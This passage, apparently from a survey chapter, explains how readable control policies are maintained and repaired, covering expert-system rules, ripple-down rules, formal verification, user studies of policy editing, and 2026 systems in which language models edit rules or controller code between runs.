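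To address the growing difficulty, DEC turned to RIME, a new rule language intended to make maintenance easier, and began writing XCON's successor in it. While DEC was still writing the successor, Soloway and colleagues assessed how much easier it might be to maintain. Their assessment therefore covers the design's potential, not its maintenance over the following years.

Yen, Juang and MacGregor argue in *Using Polymorphism to Improve Expert Systems Maintainability* that readable rules are hard to change because they usually don't specify what function they perform. They propose separating a rule's function from its implementation, as object-oriented programming does. MYCIN, an early program for diagnosing infections, had the same weakness. According to *Extensions to Rules for Explanation and Tutoring* (1983), the order of the conditions within a MYCIN rule sometimes mattered a great deal,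 and some rules existed mainly to control when others ran. These differences were hidden because all the rules had the same if-then form. For example, a rule might check that the patient is an adult before it checks for alcoholism, only so that the program won't ask about a small child's drinking. A maintainer who thinks both conditions are medical evidence might swap them or delete the first.

### Ripple-down rules

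In the late 1980s, Paul Compton and R. Jansen proposed *ripple-down rules*, a method that makes corrections easier by restricting where they can be made. A person adds a rule only when the program has handled a case wrongly, and the new rule becomes an exception to the one that gave the wrong answer. The program stores the case with the new rule.

In the complaint about late braking, the car is doing 10 m/s with a gap of 15 m, and rule 4 holds the speed when the car should coast, so the correction would go under rule 4. Suppose the case stored with rule 4 is a car at the same speed with a gap of 25 m, for which holding the speed was right. The program shows the person that the two cases differ only in the gap, and the person has to choose a condition that is true of the new case and false of the stored one. "The gap is under 2v" works, because 2v is 20 m in both cases. Rule 4 becomes "hold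 the speed, except if the gap is under 2v, then coast", and the program stores the 15 m case with the exception.

The exception can't disable the brakes, because the program reaches it only in states where rules 1 to 3 don't apply. The person also didn't need to know that those rules existed. In this basic form of the method, each correction requires a comparison with one stored case, no matter how many rules there are.

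UNSW's *Ripple Down Rules*, a summary from the Australian university where Compton's group worked, states the aim as corrections that do not degrade the program's previous competence or get harder to make as it grows. However, the comparison protects only the stored case, and the new exception also applies to every other state that reaches rule 4 with a gap under 2v. If the car had been correctly holding its speed at a steady 15 m behind another car, it would now drop back. Nobody would correct this until someone complained, and the correction would be an exception to the exception.

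Compton and Jansen had a theoretical reason for working from cases. According to UNSW's summary, experts can't explain how they reach a conclusion and instead give a justification that fits the context. XCON's history offers some support for this. DEC's experts swore they had told McDermott everything relevant to two of the subtasks, but they were wrong.

The method has had its main success in medical laboratories, where programs add comments to test results to help doctors interpret them. In PEIRS, an early system for chemical pathology, one staff pathologist with no programming skills did all the maintenance as part of his routine duties. The system gained over 950 rules in nine months. At another laboratory, pathologists later added over 16,000 rules, more than twice as many as XCON had in 1987, also as a minor extension of their normal work.

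These figures are strong evidence that people without programming training can maintain a very large rule set. They don't show that ripple-down rules would have saved XCON, which had a different task. A comment on one patient's blood test doesn't affect the next patient's, whereas one step in configuring a computer affects all the later ones. UNSW describes the method as commercially established for classification, but demonstrated only in research for areas such as configuration. Control is harder still, because a corrected action can lead the car into states unlike any stored case. A pathologist can also check a comment before it does harm, but nobody checks every action a car takes, so a missing exception may go unnoticed until it causes a collision.

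Ripple-down rules make each correction easy and safe, but they also require more corrections, because each one applies only beneath the rule that erred. Suppose the car needs more room on wet roads. In an ordinary rule list, an engineer might write one general rule for rain near the top. With ripple-down rules, the engineer has to add a wet-road exception to rule 3, another to rule 4, and a third to the coasting exception under rule 4. If a fact matters in 30 contexts, people may have to enter it 30 times, each time after a mistake in that context. If the fact later turns out to be wrong, they have to find all 30 copies.

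### Proving that an edit is safe

Testing covers only the states someone thought to try, whereas a *formal verifier* tries to prove that a property holds in every state. Trees and rule lists suit verification well because a few inequalities describe the region where each leaf or rule applies.

A verifier can check the property "whenever the gap is under v²/10, the car brakes" by going through the leaves that give any other action. For each one, it uses a solver to check whether some state satisfies the inequalities on the path to that leaf and also has a gap under v²/10. If the solver shows that no such state exists for any of these leaves, the property holds everywhere. Otherwise, the solver returns a counterexample. For the list with the coasting rule at the top, it could return a speed of 10 m/s and a gap of 5 m, where the car coasts. That would have exposed the disabled brakes without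 a test drive or anyone suspecting the new rule.

A related property is *robustness*, which means that small changes in the input do not change the action. In the printed Pong program, the paddle stays still when the vertical gap d is −0.70 and the ball's position x is 0.3. The nearest state with a different action is at d = −0.81, where the paddle moves down, so any measurement error below 0.11 in d and x would leave the paddle still.

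To prove something about a whole run, such as "the car never hits the obstacle", the verifier also needs a model of how the world responds to each action. Following every possible sequence is impractical, because a tree with 16 leaves allows up to 16¹⁰, or about a trillion, sequences of leaves in ten steps. Verifiers often look instead for an *invariant*, a condition that remains true from each step to the next.

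For the braking rule, a suitable quantity is the margin m = gap − v²/10. While the car brakes at 5 m/s², the gap shrinks at the rate v, and v²/10 shrinks at the rate (2v × 5)/10, which is also v, so m stays constant whatever the car's speed. When the car has stopped, m equals the gap, so if m is zero or more when braking starts, the car stops without hitting anything.

The proof has no errors, but it holds only for a car that slows at 5 m/s² and reacts at once, and its model did not include rain. On a wet road that allows only 4 m/s², the assumed stopping distance, v²/10, shrinks at 0.8v while the gap shrinks at v, so the margin falls throughout the stop. A car that starts to brake at 10 m/s with a gap of 10 m then needs 12.5 m to stop and hits the obstacle at about 4.5 m/s.

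Bastani and colleagues designed VIPER's extracted trees largely for such proofs. Bhupatiraju and colleagues list the kinds of property involved as correctness, stability and robustness. Bastani and colleagues proved that a tree never loses a toy game based on Pong (correctness), that a tree for balancing a pole on a cart is stable, and that a tree for Atari Pong is robust. The verifier also found the position from which an extracted tree lost.

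Bhupatiraju and colleagues also suggest that when a proof fails because a tree violates a required property, a solver could search for a changed program that satisfies it. They made the repairs by hand for CartPole, but expect this search to be useful on more complicated tasks. Once someone has written down a property, a verifier can recheck it after every edit, which addresses the problem that XCON's maintainers faced with millions of possible interactions.

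But someone first has to think of the property to check. People would have asked a verifier whether the Seaquest submarine brings its divers to the surface only if they already knew that this was the goal. Even a Pong program proven never to lose could still use the shortcut, if the proof relied on a model of the game in which the enemy's paddle always follows the ball.

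## Whether people can make the repairs: user studies

In most of the repairs described so far, researchers edited policies that their own methods had produced. Kohler and colleagues, for example, already knew about the Pong shortcut when they changed the line that contained it. XCON's maintainers and the hospital pathologists show that people other than researchers can maintain large rule sets, but those rules came from experts rather than from a computer learning by trial and error. Paleja and colleagues tested whether ordinary users could improve a learned policy they had never seen.

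### Rebuilding a teammate in Overcooked

In Overcooked-AI, two players cook and deliver soups for a shared score. Paleja and colleagues had 50 people play it with an AI partner in two kitchens. In Forced Coordination, a barrier separates the players, so they have to pass items across it. In Optional Collaboration, each player can cook alone, but a soup that mixes onions and tomatoes earns 50 points, while a soup with one ingredient earns 30. Both players move at the same time, so the AI can't raise the score just by being fast.

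Each person played four rounds in each kitchen and tried to score as high as possible in the fourth. The researchers randomly assigned ten people to each condition, which determined what happened between rounds.

| Condition | Partner | Between rounds | Person sees the tree |
|---|---|---|---|
| Editing | decision tree | the person edits the tree | yes |
| Retraining | decision tree | a program retrains the tree for five minutes | yes |
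| Visible tree | decision tree | nothing changes | yes |
| Hidden tree | decision tree | nothing changes | no |
| Network | neural network | nothing changes | no |

All four tree conditions start from the same policy, so comparing the visible tree with the hidden one shows whether seeing the policy helps, and comparing editing with the visible tree shows whether being able to change the policy helps further. In the retraining condition, a program builds a model of the person's play and adapts the tree to it, so comparing this with editing shows whether the person or the program makes better changes. The network condition differs from editing in the type of policy, what people can see and what they can change, so any of these could explain a difference in results between the two.

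The editor let people add or remove tests, choose which yes-or-no feature each test used, and change the tasks at the leaves or their probabilities. People could grow the tree to a depth of four, or up to 16 leaves, with no time limit. However, the initial trees had only two leaves in Forced Coordination and three in Optional Collaboration after pruning, so nobody had to search a long policy for a fault. People mostly had to decide what a better partner would do and express it with the 13 available features.

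### What editing achieved

The main analysis used each person's best score from the four rounds. The table gives the pairwise results, where p is the probability of a difference at least as large as the one observed if the two conditions were equivalent.

| Comparison | Forced Coordination | Optional Collaboration |
|---|---|---|
| Editing and visible tree | no significant difference | editing higher, p < 0.05 |
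| Editing and hidden tree | no significant difference | editing higher, p < 0.05 |
| Editing and retraining | no significant difference | editing higher, p < 0.05 |
| Visible and hidden tree | no significant difference | no significant difference |
| Network and editing | network higher, p < 0.001 | no significant difference |
| Network and retraining | network higher, p < 0.01 | network higher, p < 0.001 |
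| Network and visible tree | network higher, p < 0.01 | network higher, p < 0.001 |
| Network and hidden tree | network higher, p < 0.05 | network higher, p < 0.001 |

In Optional Collaboration, people who could edit the tree did better than people who could only look at it. Seeing the tree without editing it gave no measurable benefit in either kitchen. This supports the distinction between readable and editable policies, although a policy with two or three leaves may be simple enough for people to work out by playing with it, without seeing the tree.

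A person's best score can overstate how well they edit, because a bad edit doesn't lower it if another round goes well. Comparing best scores also favours the condition with the most variable scores. The best of four draws from a normal distribution is on average about one standard deviation above the mean. If the standard deviation was 60 points among editors and 30 points in the other conditions, the editors' best scores would be about 31 points higher, roughly the value of one single-ingredient soup, even if the average score was the same in every condition.

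Scores in the fourth round avoid this problem. In Optional Collaboration, the editors still did significantly better than people who could only see the tree, but their lead over the hidden-tree and retraining groups was no longer significant. So there is evidence that editing helps, but it is weaker than the best scores suggest. No group came near the 408 points that a simple handwritten cooperative strategy can earn in this kitchen.

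The editors did worse on Forced Coordination. The table's test compares average ranks, and with groups of equal size a smaller p means a larger gap, so the editing group must have had the lowest average rank of the five, though the differences among the four tree groups were not significant. Yet in the third and fourth rounds, several editors beat the best score anyone reached with the network. Editing seems to have helped some people a lot and hindered others.

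The editors' scores in this kitchen fell after the first round and later rose again. Paleja and colleagues compare this to human teams, which often go through conflict before they settle into a way of working. A simpler explanation is that people's first edits broke a policy that worked and their later edits fixed it. Such mistakes would lower scores more in this kitchen because of the barrier: if the AI stops passing items, no soup gets finished. In the other kitchen, the person can keep cooking alone.

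Only the editing and retraining groups improved significantly between the first and fourth rounds, and only in Optional Collaboration. The groups with fixed partners had as much practice at the game, so practice alone probably doesn't explain the improvement. But a significant gain in one group and a non-significant gain in another do not prove that the gains differ.

People who were familiar with decision trees improved more in Optional Collaboration and scored higher there in the fourth round. The fourth-round analysis covered all five groups, including the 20 people who never saw a tree, so the higher scores may not mean that people familiar with trees were better at editing. Familiarity with trees may partly reflect a technical background that helps with the game in general.

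The editor's usability score averaged 58, with a standard deviation of 28. Some people rated it above 75 (good) and others below 35 (poor). In Optional Collaboration, people found working with the AI more fluent when they could edit it than when it was retrained or hidden. Their ratings of the edited tree and the network did not differ significantly in either kitchen, even though the network scored much higher in Forced Coordination. People may value being able to change a partner even when this doesn't make the team more successful.

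### What the Overcooked results leave open

With ten people per group, the experiment could reliably detect only very large effects. A standard comparison of two such groups has an 80 percent chance of detecting a difference of about 1.3 standard deviations, and correcting for several comparisons raises that threshold. The study could therefore have missed a moderate benefit from seeing the tree. The participants were 18 to 32 years old, and most were engineering students, who are probably better prepared than most users to edit a decision tree.

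The network's lead is weak evidence about how easily people can edit the tree, because the network was the stronger policy from the start. In simulation, it scored 403 points to the tree's 315 in Forced Coordination and 295 to 171 in Optional Collaboration. People had only three chances to edit the tree before the final round, but in Optional Collaboration they narrowed the gap enough that it was no longer statistically significant. A fairer test of editing would start with a tree and a network that score the same.

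A higher team score also doesn't prove that the tree became a better policy. Each edited tree played only with its editor, who knew exactly what it would do, so some of the improvement may have come from people adjusting their own play. Testing the edited trees with other partners would show how much of the improvement came from the trees, and whether the edits had made them worse for anyone else.

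The Overcooked study also had no time limit and no planted fault, so it can't show how long people take to find a fault, whether they fix it, or how much other behaviour changes. Participants were trying to improve a weak partner, which is closer to writing a policy than to debugging one. Shou and colleagues deliberately spoiled good PID gains, and their method would suit an experiment with people too. Researchers could plant a known fault in a tree of 30 or 60 leaves and measure all three outcomes.

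Paleja and colleagues suggest letting people simulate an edited tree, or run a verifier on it, before the next round. This might have prevented some of the early losses in Forced Coordination. They also suggest letting people describe changes in ordinary language, because some participants found the tree editor hard to use.

### Other ways for people to correct a system

Similar experiments began outside the field of control. In *Principles of Explanatory Debugging to Personalize Interactive Machine Learning* (2015), Kulesza, Burnett and colleagues tested a program that sorts messages by topic. The program shows which words led to each prediction, and the user corrects it by changing how much those words count. Kulesza and colleagues call this *explanatory debugging* because the explanation and the correction use the same terms. Participants who used this program understood it 52 percent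 better than those who used a conventional version, and they corrected its mistakes up to twice as quickly.

This result is encouraging because the study measured corrections as well as understanding. But a message sorter is easier to repair than a control policy, because one correction doesn't affect the next message. It is also obvious how a word relates to a topic, while the reason to fetch an onion may only become clear several steps later.

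People can also correct a policy without seeing how it works. In *MILE* (2025), participants watched a real robot perform a task three times. They then supervised five runs, taking control whenever they wanted, and a program used these interventions to fine-tune the policy. Most participants rated the method's effectiveness and speed of adaptation as adequate.

Demonstration makes a correction easy to express, because a person may be able to show a movement without being able to say which condition should trigger it. But the program has to infer from a few examples where else the correction should apply, and the person can't inspect that inference. If someone steers the robot's arm around a cup, the policy might learn to avoid either cups or that part of the table, whereas an edited rule would specify which.

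A third option is to build controls into the policy during training. *Controllable Complementarity* (2025) describes Behavior Shaping, a method that gives people explicit control over a policy trained by reinforcement learning, and uses it to study whether people prefer a partner they can control. Such controls spare people from editing the policy itself, but they help with a fault only if the designers included a control for that kind of behaviour.

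### Asking experts whether they could edit a policy

Kohler and colleagues surveyed 19 machine-learning practitioners about four policies for Pong. The first was INSIGHT's polynomials and the second a long list of rules from SCoBots. The third came from NUDGE, a method that learns weights for logic rules, and the fourth was INTERPRETER's short Python program. For each policy, respondents gave scores from 0 to 10 for four things:

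- whether they could tell how much each input mattered
- whether they could follow how the policy used it
- how far they trusted the policy
- how easily they could correct suboptimal behaviour

INTERPRETER came first on all four, with NUDGE next.

The last question asked respondents to rate editability, but they did not have to edit anything, and the form's instructions said they did not have to read the policies carefully. Their scores therefore reflect how easy the policies looked to edit and don't measure whether people would succeed at editing them. That first impression could still matter in practice, since people may not attempt a repair that looks hopeless.

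The survey also compared particular policies more than types of policy. INTERPRETER's program had six tests, while the SCoBots rules filled two pages with conditions and decimal numbers. A SCoBots policy with six conditions might have done much better, and a Python program with 200 tests much worse. Respondents gave their names on the form, and the researchers had approached them directly, which may have made some of them more generous.

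Trust ratings can reveal little about whether people notice a policy's faults. Respondents to the survey gave the highest trust score to the INTERPRETER program, which still contained the test on the enemy's paddle, the shortcut that Kohler and colleagues correct elsewhere in the same paper. The form described trust as being able to check that the policy picks the correct action for the correct reasons, yet this program acted partly for the wrong reason. The other three policies also used the enemy's position, so the fault doesn't make the ranking wrong. But a follow-up question, such as "which line would you change, and why?", would have shown how many respondents noticed it.

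### Predicting an action is not the same as changing it

Many user studies ask people to predict what a policy will do. In *Optimization Methods for Interpretable Differentiable Decision Trees in Reinforcement Learning* (2019), researchers timed 15 people as they traced a decision tree, a decision list and a simplified neural network for five states each. In *ReShap*, 50 people worked out a decision tree's action in four situations from the game Ms. Pac-Man, then rated how much they trusted the tree.

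*Interpreting Neural Policies with Disentangled Tree Representations* (2022) applied the idea to driving. Ten people saw the view from the car and a logic program extracted from the network, then guessed which of two ways the car would steer. They did better than chance, and those who found the programs more helpful tended to guess better. The paper presents this as a minimal experiment.

A larger study found that people can perform worse with the format they rate as more useful. In *Natural Language Specification of Reinforcement Learning Policies through Differentiable Decision Trees* (2021), 231 people predicted an agent's actions from a tree, a program or one of two written descriptions. They predicted more accurately with the tree than with either description, yet they rated one of the descriptions as more useful than the tree. The exception was people with little computer-science experience,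 who also predicted better with that description. This is another reason for caution about the INTERPRETER survey, which collected only opinions and only from experts.

Accurately predicting what a program will do is only a small part of repairing it. Suppose someone correctly predicts that the paddle in the printed Pong program will stay still, but it should have moved down. They could change the action at that leaf, move a threshold or add a test on the ball's position. Any of these edits can correct the action in that state, but each also changes the action in a different set of other states, and a person can't tell which edit is best for those states by tracing the original program.

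People can also make a good edit without fully understanding the policy, as the Pong repair showed. Prediction is a useful first check, since someone who can't follow a policy will struggle to find its faults. But researchers would learn much more about editability if they also had people correct a wrong action and then see what else changed.

### Running time as a stand-in for readability

User studies are slow and expensive, so researchers also use automatic measures, such as the time a computer needs to choose an action. Kohler and colleagues reported that INTERPRETER's Python programs took 79 microseconds on average, compared with 236 for trees in the scikit-learn library and 466 for neural networks.

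These times depend mostly on the software that runs the policies. The Python programs and the scikit-learn trees are two versions of the same policies, with the same tests and thresholds, so their decisions should be equally easy to follow. The gap is even larger in the detailed results, where the programs average 7.9 microseconds across the 12 tasks, so the 79 looks like a misplaced decimal point. With the 7.9 figure, this measure rates the Python programs as about 30 times as readable as the trees.

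In a 2025 study, Kohler and colleagues rewrote each policy as a plain Python sequence of simple operations, which they call *unfolding*. Before unfolding, policies of the same type had nearly the same running time whatever their size. Afterwards, trees ran faster than neural networks, which matches what user studies have found about readability. But some networks had smaller files than trees with a similar number of parameters, so which policy looks more readable can depend on the measure.

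Kohler and colleagues compared their measures with the general conclusions of earlier user studies, but did not ask people to read the roughly 40,000 policies they had produced. A more basic weakness for editing is that the measures, which track file size and running speed, ignore whether variable names are meaningful. Renaming `Enemy.y` to `x7` throughout the Pong program would make the file smaller and leave its speed unchanged, so neither measure would get worse. But the shortcut would become almost impossible to spot, because nothing in the program would show that `x7` is the height of the wrong paddle.

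### Asking a language model to explain the program

Bashir, Bowling and Lelis (2023), in *Assessing the Interpretability of Programmatic Policies with Large Language Models*, propose a measure that does depend on meaning. They call it LINT, for LLM-based interpretability. One language model reads a program and explains it in ordinary language, without programming terms or line-by-line instructions. A second model sees only the explanation and tries to write the program again. A third checks the explanation for programming jargon. The score for n programs is

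LINT = (1/n) Σ B(π, π′),

where π is an original program, π′ is the reconstruction, and B measures how similarly they behave, from 0 to 1. If the explanation leaves out something important, the reconstruction should behave differently and the score should fall.

For policies in MicroRTS, a strategy game, Bashir and colleagues measured B in several ways. One was the share of states in which both programs choose the same action, but two quite different strategies may agree most of the time because much of the game consists of workers gathering resources. The researchers therefore also compared the programs' results against ten opponents and the numbers of units each program built.

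To test the LINT score, researchers made programs harder to read by adding lines that do nothing. They added 10 or 23 lines to 20 computer-written policies, and 38 or 71 to 10 human-written ones. The scores fell as more lines were added. Ordinary C programs also scored higher than winners of a contest for unreadable code. These tests show that LINT responds to obvious differences in readability, but not that it can rank two reasonably clear programs in the same order as people would.

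Bashir and colleagues warn that a language model may know more about a game than the people who are supposed to read the program. The scoring is also lenient, because it counts only the best of five reconstructions. If each attempt had a 30 percent chance of being perfect, at least one of the five would be perfect 83 percent of the time. This leniency matters for repair because a person who misunderstands a driving policy and edits it accordingly could cause a crash on the first attempt.

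A policy with a perfect LINT score can also be hard to edit. In the earlier example, a dozen rules each repeat the formula for stopping distance. One language model could explain these rules in a sentence, and another could rebuild a program from that explanation that behaves identically, perhaps with the formula written only once. The original policy would score 1, but changing the formula would still mean editing all twelve rules.

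## Language models as editors of readable policies

A language model that can explain a program can also propose changes to it. In several systems from 2026, a language model reads the records of failed runs and edits the policy between runs. The policy remains a set of rules or a program that people can read. These systems start from a particular failure, whereas the program searches described earlier try many candidates and keep the high scorers. The 2026 systems differ from one another mainly in how much the model may change at once and what test a change has to pass.

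### Kintsugi's knowledge base

*Kintsugi* (Cao, Deng and colleagues, 2026) stores a policy as a *typed knowledge base*, a file in which every entry belongs to a layer with its own format. The table gives examples from ALFWorld, a text game about household chores.

| Layer | What it holds | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Source | the raw observation | the game's text and its list of allowed commands |
| Grounding | objects and relations found in the observation | the agent is at cabinet 1 |
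| Predicates | yes-or-no tests | the container here can open and is closed |
| Ontology | general facts about objects | a microwave heats things |
| Operators | what an action needs and changes | putting a cup in a cabinet needs an open cabinet |
| Policy schemas | rules that choose the next action | if the cabinet is closed, open it |
| Monitors and recovery | failure checks and fallbacks | replace a command that the game rejects |
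| Experience | past edits and test results | this edit fixed closed cabinets |
| Goals | the steps of each type of task | find, take, heat, put away |

The language model can edit every layer except the source. A separate program, the executor, plays the game without using a language model. It checks the rules from highest to lowest priority, takes the action of the first rule whose condition holds, and logs which entries led to each action.

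A repair has five steps:

1. The executor plays a set of games and logs the observations, the true predicates, the rules that fired and the game's responses.
2. The language model reads the log and guesses which layer is at fault. If the agent picked up the wrong object, for example, the fault may lie in grounding or ontology.
3. The model proposes an edit in a fixed format, which includes the reason for it and its expected effect.
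4. A program called the applier rejects malformed edits, such as a rule that uses an undefined predicate, before anyone spends time on test games.
5. A program called the verifier plays two sets of games with the edited knowledge base. The *focused* set contains the kind of case that the edit should fix, and the *protected* set contains cases that must not get worse.

Let K be the knowledge base before the edit and K′ the one after it. M_F and M_P are the success rates on the focused and protected sets. H_F measures how smoothly the focused games go, for instance by counting invalid actions, with higher values being better. Kintsugi keeps K′ only if

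M_P(K′) ≥ M_P(K), and
either M_F(K′) > M_F(K), or M_F(K′) = M_F(K) and H_F(K′) > H_F(K).

Otherwise it restores K and records the failed proposal. The clause with H_F matters when a task needs several missing rules, because adding the first one may bring the agent closer to the goal without winning any games.

### The closed cabinet

In Cao and colleagues' main example, the agent has to put an object in a cabinet. It finds the object and carries it to the cabinet, but the cabinet is closed. The command to put the object inside fails and the situation stays the same, so the executor keeps picking the same rule.

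The repair adds a rule called OpenGoalRecep to the policy schemas. Its action is "open", and it applies when four things are true:

- the task involves putting something away
- the agent holds the right object and is ready to put it down
- the agent is at the goal container
- that container can open and is closed

Once the cabinet is open, the last condition is false, so the new rule no longer applies and the old rule puts the object inside. At a table or an already open cabinet, the new rule never applies.

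The new rule needs a higher priority than the old one because both match at a closed cabinet. The applier requires each new rule to include a priority or an insertion point, but the edit printed in the paper has neither, so a reader can't tell from it whether the repair would work.

Suppose the focused set has ten closed-cabinet games, all lost so far, and the protected set has 30 games, all won. The edit passes if it wins at least one of the ten and still wins all 30. A broader rule, "open every container you reach", might win all ten. But it wastes steps, and if that pushes a single protected game past the limit of 50 steps, the verifier rejects the edit. Cao and colleagues give this rule as an example of an edit too broad to accept.

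### Three rounds of repair in ALFWorld

Starting from a knowledge base with no rules for any task, GPT-5.5 needed three rounds of edits to win all 134 games in the test set.

| Round | Rules added | New ability | Target games won | Games already won before |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8 | find, carry and put away objects | 0/41 → 41/41 | 0 |
| 2 | 2 | look at an object under a lamp | 0/18 → 18/18 | 41 |
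| 3 | 3 | clean, heat and cool objects | 0/75 → 75/75 | 59 |

In every round, the policy still won the games it had won in earlier rounds. This is good evidence that the model can identify and add missing abilities, but weaker evidence that it can correct faulty rules, because each round added an ability the policy lacked, as in the Seaquest repair. The first round could not make anything worse, and the later rules were mostly for other types of task. Replacing a faulty rule is riskier because working behaviour may depend on it.

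In a second run, with the weaker GPT-4o as editor, the verifier played all 134 test games after every edit, so the perfect score is also not a held-out result. Cao and colleagues accordingly describe the 100 percent as complete coverage of these games and do not claim open-ended generalisation. The GPT-4o run did not test the protection against regressions either, because there were no wins to protect before the tenth edit. The first nine edits were accepted because they closed gaps that the verifier had listed, but they left the number of wins at zero. The tenth raised it to 134.

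The next table shows success rates in ALFWorld and two other text environments, a simulated online shop (WebShop) and a crafting game (TextCraft). In the middle three rows, GPT-4o chose the actions.

| Who chooses the actions | ALFWorld | WebShop | TextCraft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Executor with the knowledge base | 100% | 52% | 100% |
| GPT-4o, able to look up entries | 97.8% | 36% | 97% |
| GPT-4o, with the knowledge base in its prompt | 50% | 47% | 55% |
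| GPT-4o alone | 39.5% | 21% | 53% |
| Dual Memory, the best earlier language agent | 94.8% | 51% | 94% |

The same knowledge helped most when the executor followed it literally. The gain was smaller on WebShop because the visible product descriptions often omit the detail that determines whether a product is right, so the policy's rules can't check for it.

### Where the robot repairs stopped

On RoboSuite, a set of simulated robot-arm tasks, Kintsugi succeeded in 68 of 75 attempts, five for each of 15 tasks. It failed all five attempts at hanging a tool on a frame, one at opening a door, and one at one of the nut-assembly tasks. It had no failures on the other 12 tasks.

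In the tool-hanging task, the arm must first insert a frame into a stand. Some proposed edits brought the frame closer to the right position, but the arm had no reliable movement for holding it within the narrow gap. Kintsugi's rules only choose among available movements, so the model could describe the missing movement but could not supply it. Similarly, in a separate trial, the robot opened a cabinet door in at most 2 of 20 tries after 38 attempted edits, because the motor controller was too weak for the movement.

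RoboSuite also provides the better examples of correcting partly successful behaviour. One edit made the arm take a tall box's rotation into account when grasping it. Success with a cereal box rose from 3 of 5 to 5 of 5, and the arm succeeded in 29 of 30 attempts across the related tasks. For the nut tasks, the verifier rejected several proposed edits that fixed the arm's behaviour from one starting position but broke it from another.

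Five starting positions are too few to catch most regressions, though. If an edit breaks a random tenth of all positions, a protected set of five misses the damage 59 percent of the time (0.9⁵). A set of 59, the number of games already won before the third ALFWorld round, would miss it only 0.2 percent of the time.

### Rewriting the whole program

*Act-Observe-Rewrite* (Kumar, 2026) lets a language model replace a robot's entire Python controller after each trial. The model runs through the coding agent Claude Code and receives camera images, a log of the trial and the current code. Before writing new code, it must identify the main failure, classify the cause as vision, control logic or parameters, and select the single most useful change.

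The agent reached 100 percent success at lifting a cube in three calls to the model, and at putting a can in a bin in two. The vision code for the can first looked for a silver object, but the can appears red to the camera. The second version averaged the positions of all red pixels, so a red marker on the bin pulled the estimated position away from the can. The third version used only the largest red region.

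The agent needed 20 versions of its policy to stack one cube on another. The first few adjusted the controller and never succeeded. The agent then found that it had written the wrong sign in the formula that converts a pixel's height into a position. This error and another in the camera coordinates misplaced the cubes by 5 to 8 cm, when the task allows about 2 cm. Fixing the sign raised success to 33 percent, fixing the coordinates raised it to 45 percent, and calibration raised it to 70 percent. Changing gains or thresholds could not have corrected the sign, so this repair needed an editor that could rewrite any line.

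The final version succeeded 91 percent of the time. In the remaining failures, the gripper bumped the lower cube while placing the upper one. The agent correctly identified this cause but never found a way to avoid it.

Kumar's system goes back to the previous controller if the new code doesn't compile or start, but it doesn't require the new controller to succeed as often as the old one. Version 17 succeeded in 6 of 10 trials, while the versions before it had reached about 75 percent. That may have been bad luck, since a controller with a true success rate of 75 percent would succeed in 6 or fewer of 10 trials 22 percent of the time. Without a regression test, the system can't determine whether the new controller is worse. When OpenAI's Codex replaced Claude Code, it solved none of the three tasks. All the trials were in simulation. *VLCP* (2026) describes a system that rewrites the control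 code every few steps during a trial, which leaves a person no time to review a change before it takes effect.

### Healing office programs

*Neuro-Symbolic Computer Use* (Suh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) applies whole-program rewriting to recurring computer tasks such as expense reports. An AI agent does the task once, and a language model turns its actions into a program. The program combines ordinary code with instructions like `click("File menu")`, which a vision model carries out by finding the menu on the screen.

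The system runs the program up to five times. One language model inspects the final state of the computer, and others compare the screens before and after each step to find where things went wrong. If the program fails, the agent continues from that point, and a coding model uses what the agent did to rewrite the program, for up to five rounds. One task was to make every slide's background blue, but the keyboard shortcut for selecting all slides had no effect, so only the first slide changed. After two rounds, the program edited the presentation file directly and worked in all three test runs.

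The table gives the average success rate for one run and the share of tasks solved in all three runs. OSWorld covers everyday desktop tasks, and ScienceBoard covers scientific software.

| Benchmark and model | Agent, one run | Agent, all three | Unhealed program, all three | Healed program, one run | Healed program, all three |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ScienceBoard, GPT-5.6 Terra | 27.0% | 13.6% | 11.8% | 29.2% | 26.0% |
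| ScienceBoard, Claude Opus 5 | 38.7% | 29.6% | 9.5% | 48.7% | 42.6% |
| OSWorld, GPT-5.6 Terra | 55.9% | 34.6% | 47.1% | 53.6% | 50.4% |
| OSWorld, Claude Opus 5 | 74.1% | 68.4% | 45.2% | 72.9% | 72.0% |

Turning the agent's actions into code makes the results more consistent, and healing makes them correct more often. The healed programs cost 15 to 217 times less per run than the agent, so they recover the cost of building them after 3 to 27 runs. Suh and colleagues also built programs using only variants of a task and tested them on the original. The share that succeeded in all three runs was 55 percent when the variants changed details like dates and 60 percent when they changed the starting screen.

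The main weakness is deciding when to stop. The judges approved only 11 to 40 percent of the reliable programs, so the coding model may often rewrite a program that already works. If no version passes, the system returns the last one, even if an earlier one was better. Kintsugi's acceptance rule guards against this, but it would need a more accurate judge than these. Healing also did worse on long tasks, where the programs averaged 970 lines and solved 16.8 percent of tasks in all three runs, compared with 22.4 percent for the agent.

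### Good scores for the wrong reasons

A loop that starts from failures would probably never find the Pong shortcut, because a policy that follows the enemy's paddle still wins the original game. Kintsugi's acceptance rule might reject the one-line repair, because it doesn't raise the success rate in that game. The rule would accept the edit only if someone had added LazyEnemy, the variant in which the enemy freezes, to the focused set.

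Shindo, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Explicit Behavioral Models with Adaptive Questions and World-Model Probes*, therefore test more than the score. In their policies, a language model edits both the rules for choosing actions and a *mechanism memory*, whose entries predict what an action will do.

One test consists of questions about the game, such as what causes the player to lose a life. A language model answers them using the policy's entries and selected records of play, and an answer counts only if it is correct and this evidence supports it. For the other test, the system saves the game at some moment, plays on with one or more actions changed, and compares the outcome with the prediction. The results go into four numbers: the game score, the share of questions answered, and the accuracy of predictions for recorded and for newly played sequences. If ΔVⱼ is the change in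 the j-th number, the system normally accepts an edit when

ΔVⱼ ≥ τⱼ for at least one j, and ΔVₖ ≥ −ρₖ for every k.

Here τ is the smallest improvement that counts and ρ is the largest loss allowed. The tolerance ρ keeps random variation from blocking good edits, but losses can add up because each edit is compared only with the version before it. With a tolerance of two points, ten accepted edits could lower one of the numbers by 20 points. Also comparing every edit with a fixed earlier version would prevent this.

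| Game | Score, edits chosen by score alone | Score, edits chosen by all tests | Questions answered with support | Correct predictions after changed actions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kangaroo | 96,800 | 104,010 | 94.9% | 61% |
| Seaquest | 8,442 | 11,716 | 73.2% | 55% |
| King Kong | 1,426 | 2,726 | 85.5% | 38% |

The extra tests did not lower the score, and they revealed gaps that were not visible from the score alone. In King Kong, the policy with the best score of any method tested still mispredicted most of the changed sequences. However, a decision tree trained to make the same predictions did much worse, getting 14 to 21 percent correct.

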